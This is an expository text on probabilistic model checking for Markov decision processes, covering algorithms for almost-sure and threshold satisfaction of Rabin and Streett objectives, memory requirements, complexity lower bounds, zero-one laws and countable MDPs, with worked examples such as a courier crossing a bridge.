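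For a Rabin objective, the algorithm treats each pair (B, G) separately. An end component is good for the pair if it contains a state of G and no state of B. The algorithm deletes B, every action that might lead to a deleted state and every state left without an action. It then computes the maximal end components of what remains and keeps those that contain a state of G. This misses no good end component, because each one remains after the deletion and lies within a maximal end component that also avoids B and contains the same state of G. The first stage returns the union of the kept components over all pairs.

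In the courier's Rabin pair, B is the river and G is post 2. Deleting the river also deletes the bridge, which leaves the depot with its road and the two posts. The only maximal end component is then the pair of posts, and the algorithm keeps it because it contains post 2. The second stage restores the bridge, since a successful run may visit B finitely often on its way to a good end component.

A Streett objective needs a different procedure, because a run may visit R infinitely often as long as it also visits G infinitely often. Chatterjee and colleagues set out the basic algorithm in *Model and Objective Separation with Conditional Lower Bounds*, which first appeared in 2016. The algorithm starts with the maximal end components of the whole MDP as candidates. For each candidate, it looks for pairs (R, G) where the candidate contains a state of R but none of G. If there are none, the candidate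 is good. Otherwise, the algorithm deletes the candidate's R states for those pairs, along with every action that might lead to a deleted state and every state left without an action. The maximal end components of the remainder become new candidates.

Suppose a cleaning robot can move freely between a hall, a kitchen and a charger, and can also stay at the charger. If it mops the hall infinitely often, it must rinse the mop in the kitchen infinitely often. If it visits the kitchen infinitely often, it must empty its dirty water infinitely often at a drain, but the drain is on a floor it cannot reach. The first candidate contains all three places. The algorithm keeps the hall because the candidate includes the kitchen, but deletes the kitchen because the candidate has no drain. In the next round it deletes the hall because the kitchen is gone. The charger alone passes the test, so the robot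 can satisfy the objective by staying there forever. A designer who wants the hall clean has to add a pair that demands visits to the hall.

The deletions never destroy a good end component. If a candidate contains no state of G, neither does any end component inside it, so a good end component inside it cannot contain a state of R either. The procedure also ends quickly because each unsuccessful test removes at least one state from the candidate. The test removes all of some pair's R states, so that pair cannot cause another deletion there. With k pairs and n states, any given state therefore goes through at most min(n, k) such rounds.

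For the courier's two Streett pairs, in which R contains all states and G is post 1 or post 2, the posts pass the test immediately. The river fails because it contains a state of R and neither post, and deleting its only state leaves nothing. On the other map, where the courier crosses the bridge on every lap, the posts are not an end component because the crossing might lead to the river. The first stage then finds no good end component, which confirms that every policy fails with probability one.

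### Reaching a good end component with probability one

Let T be the union of the good end components. To find the states from which some policy reaches T with probability one, an algorithm repeats three deletions until nothing changes:

- every state from which no path leads to T
- every action, outside T, that might lead to a deleted state
- every state outside T that has no action left.

No policy reaches T with probability one from a deleted state, because either T is out of reach or every action might lead to a state the algorithm has already deleted. Each remaining state has a path to T that uses only actions that cannot leave the remaining states. The controller follows this path, and if a random transition takes it off the path, it follows a new one from the state it lands in. By the pⁿ argument, it therefore reaches T with probability one.

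For the courier, T consists of the two posts. The river has no path to T, so the algorithm deletes the river and then the bridge. The depot still has the road, so the algorithm keeps it, and the courier can succeed almost surely from there. If the road is closed, deleting the bridge leaves the depot with no action, so the courier cannot succeed almost surely from there.

The running example in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems* by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues shows how a single action, here a reset, can change the result. A system can try to finish a task by a safe procedure, which succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns the system to the start, or by a risky one, which succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise leads to a failed state, from which the system can reset. Every state has a path to T, the state in which the task is finished, so the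 search deletes nothing, and repeating either procedure finishes the task with probability one. The risky procedure takes two attempts on average and the safe one about 3.3. Without the reset, the failed state would have no path to T, and the search would delete both that state and the risky procedure. Repeating the safe procedure would still finish the task almost surely.

Chatterjee and colleagues show that the search takes only linear time once an algorithm has found the maximal end components and merged each into a single state. Merging does not change the result because, from any state in an end component, a controller can reach every other with probability one, so either all of them can reach T almost surely or none can.

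### Computing the highest probability

The threshold question needs the highest probability of reaching T. A linear program computes it with one variable x(s) per state:

minimise Σₛ x(s), subject to

- x(s) = 1 for every s in T
- x(s) ≥ Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′) for every s outside T and every action a available in s
- x(s) ≥ 0 for every s.

With the road closed, the courier's depot has the single constraint x(depot) ≥ 0.98 + 0.02 · x(river), because x is 1 at post 1. The river only leads back to itself, so its constraint is x(river) ≥ x(river), which every number satisfies. Minimising gives x(river) = 0 and x(depot) = 0.98, so the depot meets a threshold of 0.95 but not one of 0.99. Opening the road adds the constraint x(depot) ≥ 0.5 + 0.5 · x(depot), which simplifies to x(depot) ≥ 1, so the highest probability is then 1.

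The program minimises, although the controller's goal is to maximise the probability of success, because the constraints also allow solutions that are too large. For instance, setting x(river) to one satisfies the river's constraint, but it would mean that the courier still succeeds after falling in. Waiting can also allow values that are too large. If the courier may wait at the depot while the road is closed, the constraint for waiting is x(depot) ≥ x(depot), and every value from 0.98 to one satisfies all the constraints. Values above 0.98 are too large because they include future success that never happens.

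The least solution of the constraints gives the highest probability of reaching T from each state. To prove this, let vₖ(s) be the highest probability of reaching T from s within k steps, and let x be any solution. In every state v₀ ≤ x, since v₀ is one in T and zero elsewhere. Now suppose that vₖ ≤ x. Outside T, vₖ₊₁(s) is the largest value of Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) · vₖ(s′) over the actions a. Each of these sums is at most Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′), which is at most x(s), so vₖ₊₁ ≤ x. By induction, vₖ ≤ x for every k. As k grows, vₖ rises to the highest probability of reaching T in any number of steps, so this probability is also at most x. The highest probabilities themselves satisfy the constraints, so they are the least solution.

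To obtain a policy, the controller picks in each state an action whose constraint holds with equality. The chosen actions must also make progress towards T, as in the almost-sure case. For the waiting courier, both taking the bridge and waiting give equality at 0.98, but a policy that waits forever succeeds with probability zero.

In principle, the linear program also answers the almost-sure question, since its result is one exactly where some policy succeeds almost surely. In floating-point arithmetic, the graph search is safer. If the bridge held with probability 1 − 10⁻¹² and the road were closed, the courier's success probability would differ from one by less than the error of a solver accurate to six decimal places. The graph search uses only the fact that the bridge might lead to the river, so it correctly finds that no policy succeeds almost surely.

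### A threshold measures the risk of not arriving

The highest probability of satisfying the objective equals the highest probability of reaching T. Under any policy, almost every successful run settles into a good end component and so enters T, so the policy's probability of success is at most its probability of reaching T. A controller can achieve the highest probability by following a policy that maximizes the probability of reaching T and then, on arrival, switching to one that succeeds almost surely. Chatterjee (2012) states this result for parity objectives in lecture slides.

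So a threshold below one measures only the risk of never reaching a good end component. If the courier has a 0.98 chance of success from the depot, the missing 0.02 is entirely the risk of the first crossing. The chance of success becomes one when the courier reaches post 1 and zero if the courier ends up in the river. A threshold of 0.95 cannot describe a system that runs well for a while and then wears out, unless the wear leads to a state from which the controller can no longer reach a good end component, in which case it had not yet reached one.

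This applies to the best policy. A particular policy may enter a good end component and still fail, like the policy that alternates between g and b with longer and longer stays in each. If a policy satisfies the objective with probability at least λ, the controller can change it to switch to almost-sure behaviour on entering T without lowering the success probability. A designer therefore never has to accept risk inside T to meet a threshold, although the threshold requirement alone doesn't rule that risk out.

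The result also implies that the highest success probability from a state is either zero or at least pⁿ, where p is the smallest non-zero transition probability. If any path leads from the state to T, a shortest such path has fewer than n steps, and the controller can follow it with probability at least pⁿ.

### Almost-sure Rabin satisfaction without choosing a pair

A policy can satisfy a Rabin objective with probability one without satisfying any particular pair with probability one. Suppose lightning destroys one of the website's two servers, each with probability 0.5, and the other keeps answering requests without ever crashing again. Every run satisfies the owner's Rabin objective, but each server's pair holds with probability only 0.5, and the controller cannot influence which server survives.

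The two-stage method gives the correct answer here because it combines the good end components of all pairs before computing any probability. One of these components contains the state in which only server 1 works, and another contains the state in which only server 2 works. A run from the initial state reaches their union with probability one. A program that ran both stages separately for each pair and reported the highest probability would return 0.5 and wrongly reject any threshold above 0.5.

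Chatterjee and colleagues distinguish a disjunctive objective, in which different runs may satisfy different conditions, from a disjunctive query, in which some policy must satisfy a single condition with probability one. The two coincide in ordinary graphs, where a policy produces a single run, but not in MDPs. Conjunctions have no such difference. If a policy satisfies each of finitely many conditions with probability one, the runs that fail any of them have total probability zero, so the policy also satisfies all of them together with probability one. A policy therefore satisfies a Streett objective almost surely exactly when it satisfies every pair almost surely.

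Almost-sure satisfaction of the disjunctive objective can be decided in polynomial time because the objective is prefix-independent. Its conditions only require finitely many visits to the set Tᵢ, so earlier visits don't matter. If the conditions were instead "never visit Tᵢ", the controller would have to track which of the k sets the run had already visited, and there are 2ᵏ possibilities. Chatterjee and colleagues report that deciding almost-sure satisfaction is then PSPACE-complete, which makes an efficient algorithm unlikely.

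### Memory and randomisation

Chatterjee and Henzinger report that, for a Rabin objective, a memoryless deterministic policy achieves the highest probability in every finite MDP. Within an end component that is good for a pair (B, G), such a policy can choose one state g of G and always take an action that might bring the run one step closer to g. The run then visits g infinitely often with probability one and never visits B.

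When end components that are good for different pairs overlap, the controller must avoid mixing their policies. It can put the components in a fixed order and, in each state, follow the policy of the first component that contains the state. The run can then move to an earlier component but never back to a later one, so it changes component only finitely often. In the component where it stays, it almost surely visits the chosen state g infinitely often. Outside T, a memoryless deterministic policy is also enough to reach T with the highest probability.

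Streett objectives can require more. Suppose the courier's two posts are both next to a hub, and after visiting either post the courier returns to the hub. The courier must visit both posts infinitely often, so the objective again has two Streett pairs with all states in R. A memoryless deterministic policy always chooses the same post at the hub and never visits the other one, so it fails on every run. There are two remedies:

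| Policy at the hub | Memory | Guarantee | Longest possible gap between visits to post 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate between the posts | One bit | Sure | One visit to post 1 |
| Toss a fair coin | None | Almost sure | No limit |

A biased coin also works, though a coin that picks post 2 only once in a hundred tosses leaves long gaps.

With k Streett pairs, a deterministic policy needs to remember at most k positions inside a good end component. For each pair whose R set intersects the component, the policy chooses one state of G in the component, and it visits the chosen states in turn. A randomised policy needs no such memory if it chooses uniformly among the component's actions. If two good Streett components overlap, their union is also good, because whenever one of them contains an R state, it also contains a G state from the same pair. The maximal good components therefore never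 overlap.

Chatterjee, De Alfaro and Henzinger (2004), in *Trading memory for randomness*, prove more generally that randomised memoryless policies achieve the highest probability for every Müller objective in MDPs. A Müller objective lists exactly which sets of states a run may visit infinitely often. Rabin and Streett objectives are special cases.

Replacing memory with randomisation works only because there is no opponent and the MDP is finite. *Dicing on the Streett* (Horn, 2007) shows that in two-player stochastic games, the known lower bound on the memory of deterministic winning strategies for a Streett objective also applies to randomised ones. *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2017) shows that in infinite MDPs, some objectives require infinite memory even when optimal policies exist.

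### Why Rabin objectives take longer to check

In 2016, Chatterjee and colleagues showed that, under two widely believed assumptions, deciding almost-sure satisfaction is harder for Rabin objectives than for Streett objectives. The two objectives are complements, and both have polynomial-time algorithms in MDPs. In two-player games, deciding the winner is NP-complete for Rabin objectives and coNP-complete for Streett objectives. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, these similarities had led researchers to consider the two equivalent for algorithmic purposes in graphs and MDPs.

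They measure an MDP by the n vertices and m edges of its graph, in which random choices have their own vertices. There are k pairs, and b is the total size of the sets in them. MEC is the time needed to find the maximal end components, which was then at most about min(n², m^1.5).

| | Streett | Rabin |
|---|---|---|
| Basic algorithm | (MEC + b) · min(n, k) | k · MEC |
| Best upper bound in 2016 | min(n², m√(m log n)) + b log n | k · MEC |
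| Conditional lower bounds | None beyond linear time | About k · n² and about m² |

The improved Streett algorithm avoids recomputing the maximal end components after every deletion. It splits each candidate into groups of vertices that can all reach each other, and deletes the random vertices that might lead out of a group. When a candidate splits, the algorithm keeps its existing records for the largest part and builds new ones only for the smaller parts. Each smaller part is at most half the size of the original, so a vertex can be in a smaller part at most log₂ n times, or about 20 times for a million vertices. This explains the factor log n next to b.

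The lower bound of about k · n² for Rabin objectives assumes that no combinatorial algorithm multiplies two n × n matrices of zeros and ones substantially faster than in n³ steps. "Combinatorial" excludes the algebraic shortcuts known as fast matrix multiplication. Equivalently, no such algorithm finds a triangle, three vertices that are all connected to each other, substantially faster than in n³ steps. Chatterjee and colleagues turn the search for a triangle into a question about a disjunction of conditions. For Rabin pairs, the construction works as follows.

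To find a triangle in a graph, one can build a new graph from four copies of its vertices, with each original edge leading from one copy to the next. A start vertex has an edge to every vertex in the first copy and an edge from every vertex in the fourth. Each vertex v of the original graph gets a Rabin pair in which B contains every vertex of the first and fourth copies except the two copies of v, and G contains all vertices. A run that satisfies this pair eventually leaves and returns to the start only through v, and in between it passes through two other vertices that form a triangle with v. Conversely, if v is in a triangle, the controller can satisfy the pair by following that triangle forever. The new graph has about 4n vertices and n pairs, so a combinatorial Rabin algorithm taking substantially fewer than k · n² steps would find triangles in substantially fewer than n³ steps.

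The bound of about m² depends on the strong exponential time hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, there is no constant c < 2 such that, for every k, the satisfiability of formulas with n variables and at most k literals per clause can be decided in about cⁿ steps. The hypothesis implies that, given two lists of N short vectors of zeros and ones, no algorithm can decide substantially faster than in N² steps whether some vector in the first list is orthogonal to one in the second, meaning that the two have no position where both are one.

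In each round of this construction, the controller picks a vector x from the first list, and the MDP randomly moves to a position where x is one, then to a vector from the second list that is also one there. Each vector y in the second list has a Rabin pair with B = {y} and all vertices in G. If x and y are orthogonal, the controller can avoid y by always choosing x. If no x and y are orthogonal, every y has a positive probability of appearing in each round, whatever the controller chooses, so every y appears infinitely often with probability one and all the pairs fail. The MDP has about N log N edges, so an algorithm substantially faster than m² would contradict the hypothesis.

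The difference between the objectives is largest when there are many pairs. If the number of pairs is proportional to n and the sets are not too large, the 2016 algorithm takes about n² steps for Streett, while a combinatorial algorithm for Rabin needs about n³. For 10,000 vertices this is a factor of 10,000, leaving aside constants and smaller factors. The extra work arises in the first stage, where the Rabin algorithm deletes a different set B from the full MDP for each pair and so starts again k times. For Streett, all pairs act on the same shrinking collection of non-overlapping candidates.

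The gap can exist even though the objectives are complements, because a Streett algorithm that finds a policy failing the Rabin objective does not show whether another policy satisfies it.

Later work made the algorithms for Streett objectives faster still. *Symbolic Algorithms for Graphs and Markov Decision Processes with Fairness Objectives* (2018) adapts the basic algorithm to symbolic computation, which operates on sets of states rather than individual states. The adapted algorithm needs at most about min(n, k) times as many set operations as finding the maximal end components. *Near-Linear Time Algorithms for Streett Objectives in Graphs and MDPs* (Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues, 2019) gives a randomised algorithm whose expected running time is m + b up to logarithmic factors. Only those factors could be improved, because any algorithm has to read the input, which has size about m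 + b.

The 2019 algorithm uses a data structure that tracks which vertices can reach each other as edges are deleted, so the algorithm doesn't have to start again after each deletion. The data structure's time bound holds only if the order of deletions doesn't depend on its random choices. The algorithm therefore sorts the newly separated groups before it continues.

The same paper gives an algorithm that finds maximal end components in near-linear expected time. Using it in the basic Rabin algorithm reduces the running time to about k · m, again up to logarithmic factors and the time needed to read the pairs. This matches the conditional lower bounds, because a dense graph has m close to n² and the construction with vectors has k close to m. The gap between the objectives therefore remains, and for sparse MDPs with about as many pairs as edges it grows to roughly m for Streett against m²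 for Rabin. The paper leaves open whether a deterministic algorithm can improve on the 2016 bound for Streett objectives.

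## Zero-one laws and proofs by contradiction, 2004 to 2020

If a memoryless policy in a finite MDP satisfies a prefix-independent objective with probability at least some fixed m > 0 from every state, then it satisfies the objective with probability one from every state. A bound from the initial state alone is not enough, since a policy can satisfy the objective from there with probability exactly 0.95.

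The size of m doesn't matter, so a guarantee of 0.01 from every state has the same consequence as a guarantee of 0.95. The guarantee also needs to hold only in the states that the policy can reach from the initial state. For the courier who always takes the road, these are the depot and the two posts, so the river doesn't need to be checked.

### A finite proof by contradiction

Suppose a memoryless policy satisfies a Rabin or Streett objective with probability at least m from every state, but with probability below one from some state s. Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a finite Markov chain with the same states. A run from s almost surely enters a bottom component and visits every state in that component infinitely often. So within each bottom component, either almost all runs satisfy the objective or almost all violate it.

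If almost all runs succeeded in every bottom component reachable from s, the policy would succeed from s with probability one. Therefore, the policy must succeed with probability zero from the states in some reachable bottom component, which contradicts the lower bound m.

The lowest success probability among the states a memoryless policy can reach is therefore either zero or one.

For the simpler objective of reaching a target, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) give a proof based only on counting steps in *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs*. From each state s, the policy reaches the target within kₛ steps with probability pₛ > 0. Let k be the largest kₛ and p the smallest pₛ. In every block of k steps, the policy reaches the target with probability at least p, so, as in a Markov chain, it eventually reaches the target with probability one.

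Both proofs need a finite number of states, because an infinite Markov chain may have no bottom component and the numbers kₛ may have no maximum. A more general proof uses only the bound m and a theorem about how probabilities change as a run unfolds.

### Lévy's zero-one law

After each step of a random run, one can calculate the probability that the whole run will have a certain property, given the steps so far. Lévy's zero-one law states that, with probability one, this value tends to one if the run has the property and to zero if it doesn't.

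*How to Play in Infinite MDPs* (Kiefer, 2022) illustrates the law with a walk on the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. From 0 the walk always steps to 1. From any other number it steps up with probability 2/3 and down with probability 1/3. The property is that a walk starting at 0 returns to 0 exactly once.

From position x, the walk eventually reaches 0 with probability (1/2)^x. The observer's number starts at 1/4, because the walk steps to 1, returns to 0 with probability 1/2, and then never returns again with probability 1/2. At every later position x before the first return, the number is (1/2)^(x+1). After one return, the number is 1/2 at position 0 and 1 − (1/2)^x at every other position x. After a second return, the number stays zero.

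| Positions so far | Observer's number at each position |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

The number can fall as well as rise. If the walk in the second row steps back from 3 to 2, the number drops from 7/8 to 3/4. But the walk drifts upwards, so the number tends to one unless the walk returns to 0.

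The law has a short proof. Let A be the set of runs with the property, and choose a small ε > 0. By a standard result of measure theory, we can choose N and a set A′ that depends only on the first N steps so that the runs in exactly one of A and A′ have total probability at most ε². From step N onwards, the observer knows whether the run is in A′. Let d be the probability, given the history so far, that the run is in exactly one of A and A′. If the run is in A′, the observer's number is at least 1 − d, and otherwise it is at most d.

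The last step is to show that d rarely becomes large. Let q be the probability that d exceeds ε at some point. When d first exceeds ε, the run has a chance of more than ε of belonging to only one of the sets, so the overall probability of belonging to only one is at least qε. That probability is at most ε², so q is at most ε. The observer's number therefore stays within ε of the correct answer from step N onwards, except on runs of total probability at most ε + ε². Since this holds for every ε, the number converges to the correct answer with probability one.

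### The general proof

Let sₙ be the state after n steps of a run under the memoryless policy. The policy's choices don't depend on how the run reached sₙ, and the objective is prefix-independent, so the observer's probability of success after n steps equals the probability of success from sₙ, which is at least m.

If the failing runs had positive total probability, then by Lévy's zero-one law the conditional probability of success, given the run so far, would tend to zero on almost all of them. At some step it would drop below m, which contradicts the lower bound. The policy therefore succeeds with probability one.

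This argument does not depend on the number of states, so it also covers MDPs with countably many states. It applies to any prefix-independent objective with a well-defined probability.

### From concurrent games to robust MDPs

The lemma comes from game theory. Chatterjee (2007), in *Concurrent games with tail objectives*, studied games on a finite set of states in which two players choose their moves simultaneously and chance then picks the next state. "Tail objective" is another name for a prefix-independent objective. Chatterjee proved that if a player's value is positive in some state, then it equals 1 in some state, possibly a different one. This "positive limit-one property" was first presented at a conference in 2006.

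Chatterjee's property implies that if a player's value is positive in every state, it is one in every state. If it were below one in some state s, the opponent's value in s would be positive, because the two players' values in a state sum to one. The opponent's objective is the complement of the player's and is also prefix-independent, so by the same property the opponent would have value one in some state t. The player's value in t would then be zero, which contradicts the assumption that it is positive in every state.

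The result concerns values, and in concurrent games a player with value one may have no strategy that succeeds with probability one. Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux (2023), in *Sub-game optimal strategies in concurrent games with prefix-independent objectives*, recall a more extreme example, in which the player has to visit certain states infinitely often and the game has value one, but every finite-memory strategy has value zero.

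Bordais and colleagues also use Lévy's law to prove that if a countable Markov chain with a prefix-independent objective has a state from which the probability of success is below one, then it has other states from which that probability is arbitrarily close to zero. This is the contrapositive of the lemma, since fixing a memoryless policy turns an MDP into such a chain.

Asadi and colleagues extend the lemma to robust MDPs, in which an adversary picks the transition probabilities at each step from a given set. Their version covers parity objectives and deterministic memoryless policies, and they say it was inspired by Chatterjee's 2007 paper. Because the adversary can change the probabilities from one visit to the next, fixing the policy no longer produces a finite Markov chain, so the proof that uses bottom components fails.

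The proof from Lévy's law still works with a small change. The probability of success given the first n steps may differ from that of a new run from sₙ, because the adversary can remember the history. But the policy guarantees at least m from sₙ against every adversary, including one that behaves from the start exactly as this one does after step n, so the probability still never drops below m. The lemma is a central step in proving that their algorithm for almost-sure satisfaction is correct.

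### Why limit-sure and almost-sure coincide in finite MDPs

In 2004, Zielonka's *Perfect-information Stochastic Parity Games* gave a self-contained proof that both players have optimal deterministic memoryless strategies in finite parity games where players take turns and some moves are random. An MDP is such a game with only one player, so if a parity objective in a finite MDP has value one, some policy satisfies it with probability one. Limit-sure satisfaction of these objectives therefore implies almost-sure satisfaction.

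The lemma gives another proof, which applies directly to Rabin and Streett objectives. Let W be the set of states with value one, and call an action in W risky if it can lead out of W. Let p be the smallest non-zero transition probability and c the highest value of any state outside W, so c is below one. If every state is in W, no action is risky and the next step is unnecessary.

Suppose a policy succeeds from a state in W with probability at least 1 − ε, and let r be the probability that it ever takes a risky action. The first risky action leads out of W with probability at least p, and from there the policy fails with probability at least 1 − c. The probability of failure is therefore at least r · p · (1 − c). Since it is also at most ε, r is at most ε / (p(1 − c)).

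Suppose the courier tries the road k times and then takes the bridge. W contains the depot and the posts, and the bridge is the only risky action. ε is 0.02 × 0.5^k, p is 0.02 and c is 0, so the bound on r is 0.5^k, which is exactly the probability that the courier ends up taking the bridge.

If ε is small enough, the policy has a positive probability of succeeding without ever taking a risky action. Deleting the risky actions therefore leaves an MDP on W in which success has positive probability from every state. In a finite MDP, a single memoryless policy achieves the highest success probability from every state, though it may need to randomise for Streett objectives. Let m be this policy's lowest success probability over the states of W. Since W is finite, m is positive, and by the lemma the policy succeeds with probability one from every state of W.

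Whether some policy can succeed with probability at least 0.95 and whether some policy can succeed with probability one can have different answers only if the MDP has a reachable state of value zero. If the answers differ, the value of the initial state is below one. By the finite proof, a memoryless policy that is optimal from every state can then reach a state from which it succeeds with probability zero. Since the policy is optimal there too, that state has value zero.

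With the road closed, the river has value zero. If a rescue boat returned the courier from the river to the depot with probability 0.001 per day, every state would have positive value, and the courier could satisfy the objective with probability one by trying the bridge again after each rescue. A designer could then require probability one without making the problem infeasible, although some rescues would take years.

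### Dropping the assumptions

The lemma requires the threshold to hold from every reachable state, not just the initial one. With the road closed, the courier succeeds with probability 0.98 from the depot but with probability zero from the river. Raising the threshold at the depot doesn't help, because the courier might still end up in the river even if the bridge were much safer.

Prefix-independence is also necessary. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the objective "the next toss is heads" has probability one half from every state. Lévy's law still holds, and the probability of success given the tosses so far becomes zero or one after the first toss. But a new run from the current state would still succeed with probability one half, because its "next toss" is a different toss. The proof of the lemma needs these two probabilities to be equal. They are equal for the prefix-independent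 objective "heads comes up infinitely often", which has probability one.

Adding two states that a run never leaves, "won" and "lost", would make "the next toss is heads" prefix-independent. But success from "lost" would have probability zero, so the threshold would no longer hold from every state. *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* uses the same device for reaching or avoiding a target, by making the target a set of states that a run cannot leave.

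A policy with memory can meet the threshold from every state without meeting it after every history. In the MDP with states g and b, suppose the objective is again to stay in g forever from some point on. A policy tosses a fair coin at the start, then goes to g after heads or b after tails and stays there. It succeeds with probability 0.5 from both states and needs only one bit of memory, but the lemma fails because the probability of success after tails is zero. For the lemma to hold for policies with memory, the threshold has to be met from every combination of state and memory content that a run can reach.

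In an infinite Markov chain, finally, it isn't enough for every state to have a positive probability of success. Consider a walk on 0, 1, 2 and so on that stops at 0 and otherwise moves up with probability 0.51 and down with probability 0.49. Let r be the probability of ever reaching 0 from 1. The walk can step down at once, or it can step up to 2 and then has to come down two levels, each with probability r. This gives

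r = 0.49 + 0.51 · r²

with the solutions 1 and 49/51. As with the linear program for reaching a target, the least solution is the correct one. From x, the walk has to come down x levels, so it reaches 0 with probability (49/51)^x.

| Starting point x | Probability of reaching 0 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.961 |
| 10 | 0.670 |
| 100 | 0.018 |
| 1000 | about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

Starting from 1, the walk meets even a threshold of 0.95. Its success probability is positive from every state but has no positive lower bound, so the lemma doesn't apply, and a proof certificate for this walk must allow the probability to depend on x. If the walk also jumped to 0 with probability 0.001 at every step, 0.001 would be a lower bound from every state, and the walk would reach 0 with probability one.

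A ceiling has the same effect. If the walk always steps back down on reaching 1000, it has only finitely many states, so it reaches 0 with probability one. But starting from 1, reaching 0 takes more than 10¹⁹ steps on average. A computer simulating a billion steps per second would need about 370 years, so the increase in probability from 0.961 to 1 may make no difference in practice.

### MDPs with infinitely many states

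With infinitely many states, a value of one no longer guarantees that some policy succeeds with probability one. Suppose the courier walks along an endless riverbank with bridges numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. At bridge n, the courier can cross or walk on to bridge n + 1. Crossing leads to the river with probability 2⁻ⁿ and otherwise to the posts, and the courier can never leave the river.

A courier who crosses at bridge 10 succeeds with probability about 0.999, and later bridges are safer. The value at bridge 1 is therefore one. But every bridge carries some risk, and a courier who never crosses is certain to fail, so no policy succeeds with probability one. The objective is limit-sure but not almost-sure, and no optimal policy exists.

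The argument for finite MDPs fails for the riverbank MDP because it has no smallest positive transition probability p. The courier can choose a risky action with probability 1 and still have only a tiny chance of failure. Deleting the risky actions removes every bridge, so the courier walks forever.

Memoryless policies still suffice for reaching a target with probability one whenever this is possible. Kiefer presents a proof of this result, Ornstein's from 1969, that uses the same argument as the lemma. The proof first removes every state from which no policy reaches the target almost surely, and makes the target a state that the run never leaves. All the remaining states have value one, so by another theorem of Ornstein's, a single deterministic memoryless policy reaches the target with probability at least 1/2 from each of them. By Lévy's law, this policy's success probability is one.

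Rabin and Streett objectives are harder, and *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* proves that satisfying them almost surely can require infinite memory. Its example has the same structure as the riverbank, except that the courier always returns to bridge 1 after reaching the far bank or falling into the river. The courier has to reach the far bank infinitely often and fall in only finitely often, which is a single Rabin pair with the river as B and the far bank as G.

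A courier who uses bridge 1 in the first round, bridge 2 in the second and so on succeeds with probability one. The probability of any fall after round n is at most 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹ + 2⁻ⁿ⁻² + …, which equals 2⁻ⁿ and tends to zero as n grows. Almost surely, therefore, the falls eventually stop and the courier reaches the far bank in every later round. This policy requires the courier to count rounds without limit.

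Every finite-memory policy succeeds with probability zero. Each time the courier returns to bridge 1, the memory content determines the probability of falling in before the next return. Some memory contents may make the courier walk on forever without reaching the far bank again. Every other content leads to a fall with positive probability. Since there are finitely many contents, the smallest of these probabilities is positive, so a courier who keeps returning falls in infinitely often with probability one.

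The same objective in Streett form needs two pairs. One has all states as R and the far bank as G. The other has the river as R and an empty G, which allows only finitely many falls. Objectives with a single Streett pair are easier. For these, *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* shows that if every state has only finitely many possible successors and an optimal policy exists, then some deterministic memoryless policy is optimal. In finite MDPs, Rabin objectives are easier than Streett objectives, as the example of the hub between the two posts illustrates.

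Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2020) showed in *Strategy Complexity of Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* that deterministic policies for parity objectives need only one bit of memory and a step counter, which records how many steps the run has taken. Such policies can come within any ε of the value, and can achieve it exactly if any policy can. A Rabin or Streett objective becomes a parity objective in a product with a finite automaton, so a step counter and a fixed number of bits are enough for these objectives too.

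The proof relies heavily on Lévy's zero-one law. On almost every successful run, the probability of success tends to one, and so does the probability that one particular even number will be the highest to occur infinitely often. A simple way to come within ε of the value is to follow a good policy for a long time, then choose such a number and pursue it forever. This would need extra bits to store the choice, and more bits for objectives with more numbers. Kiefer and colleagues avoid these extra bits by fixing the policy's choices region by region, so that a run entering the region for one number is likely to stay there.

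Some infinite MDPs behave more like finite ones because they have a finite description. *One-Counter Stochastic Games* (Brázdil, Brožek and Etessami, 2010) studies systems with finitely many control states and a counter that changes by at most one per step. One example is a version of the walk in which a controller influences the direction. If the value of reaching counter zero is one, a deterministic memoryless policy that ignores the size of the counter reaches zero with probability one. For MDPs, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether the value is one. A finite description doesn't always remove the need for memory, though, because a counter of this kind is enough to build the example in which a single Rabin pair requires infinite memory, as *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* points out.

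## Several objectives, each with its own required probability, 2007 to 2026

Most systems have to meet several requirements, and a designer may want a stronger guarantee for some than for others. A robot might have to avoid harm almost surely and finish its task with probability at least 0.9. Requiring probability one for both might rule out every policy, while a threshold of 0.9 for both would allow harm on one run in ten. Baier and colleagues' 2025 paper on certificates gives the example of a server that should answer every request with probability above 0.9 and fail with probability below 0.01.

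### Joint guarantees from separate ones

Suppose one policy satisfies each of k properties with probability at least λ. Each property fails with probability at most 1 − λ, so at least one fails with probability at most k(1 − λ). The policy therefore satisfies all k properties together with probability at least 1 − k(1 − λ). With λ = 0.95, this lower bound is 0.90 for two properties, 0.50 for ten, and zero for twenty. To guarantee ten properties jointly with probability 0.95, a designer needs 0.995 for each.

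If two properties each fail on 5% of runs, those probabilities alone guarantee only that both hold on at least 90% of runs. Both hold on exactly 90% if the failures never occur on the same run, on 90.25% if the failures are independent, and on 95% if they always coincide.

Properties that a policy satisfies almost surely add nothing to the sum of failure probabilities, so the policy also satisfies their conjunction almost surely, as with the pairs of a Streett objective. If the policy satisfies one more property with probability 0.9, all the properties hold together with probability 0.9.

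A designer who needs several properties to hold on the same run can put a single threshold on their conjunction, which is also an omega-regular objective. Separate thresholds are weaker because different runs may satisfy different properties. For example, two mutually exclusive properties can each have probability 0.5.

### Policies designed separately

The bound applies only when a single policy achieves all the separate probabilities. Having a different policy for each property is not enough. In the MDP with states g and b, one policy stays in g forever and another visits b infinitely often, each with probability one, but no run does both.

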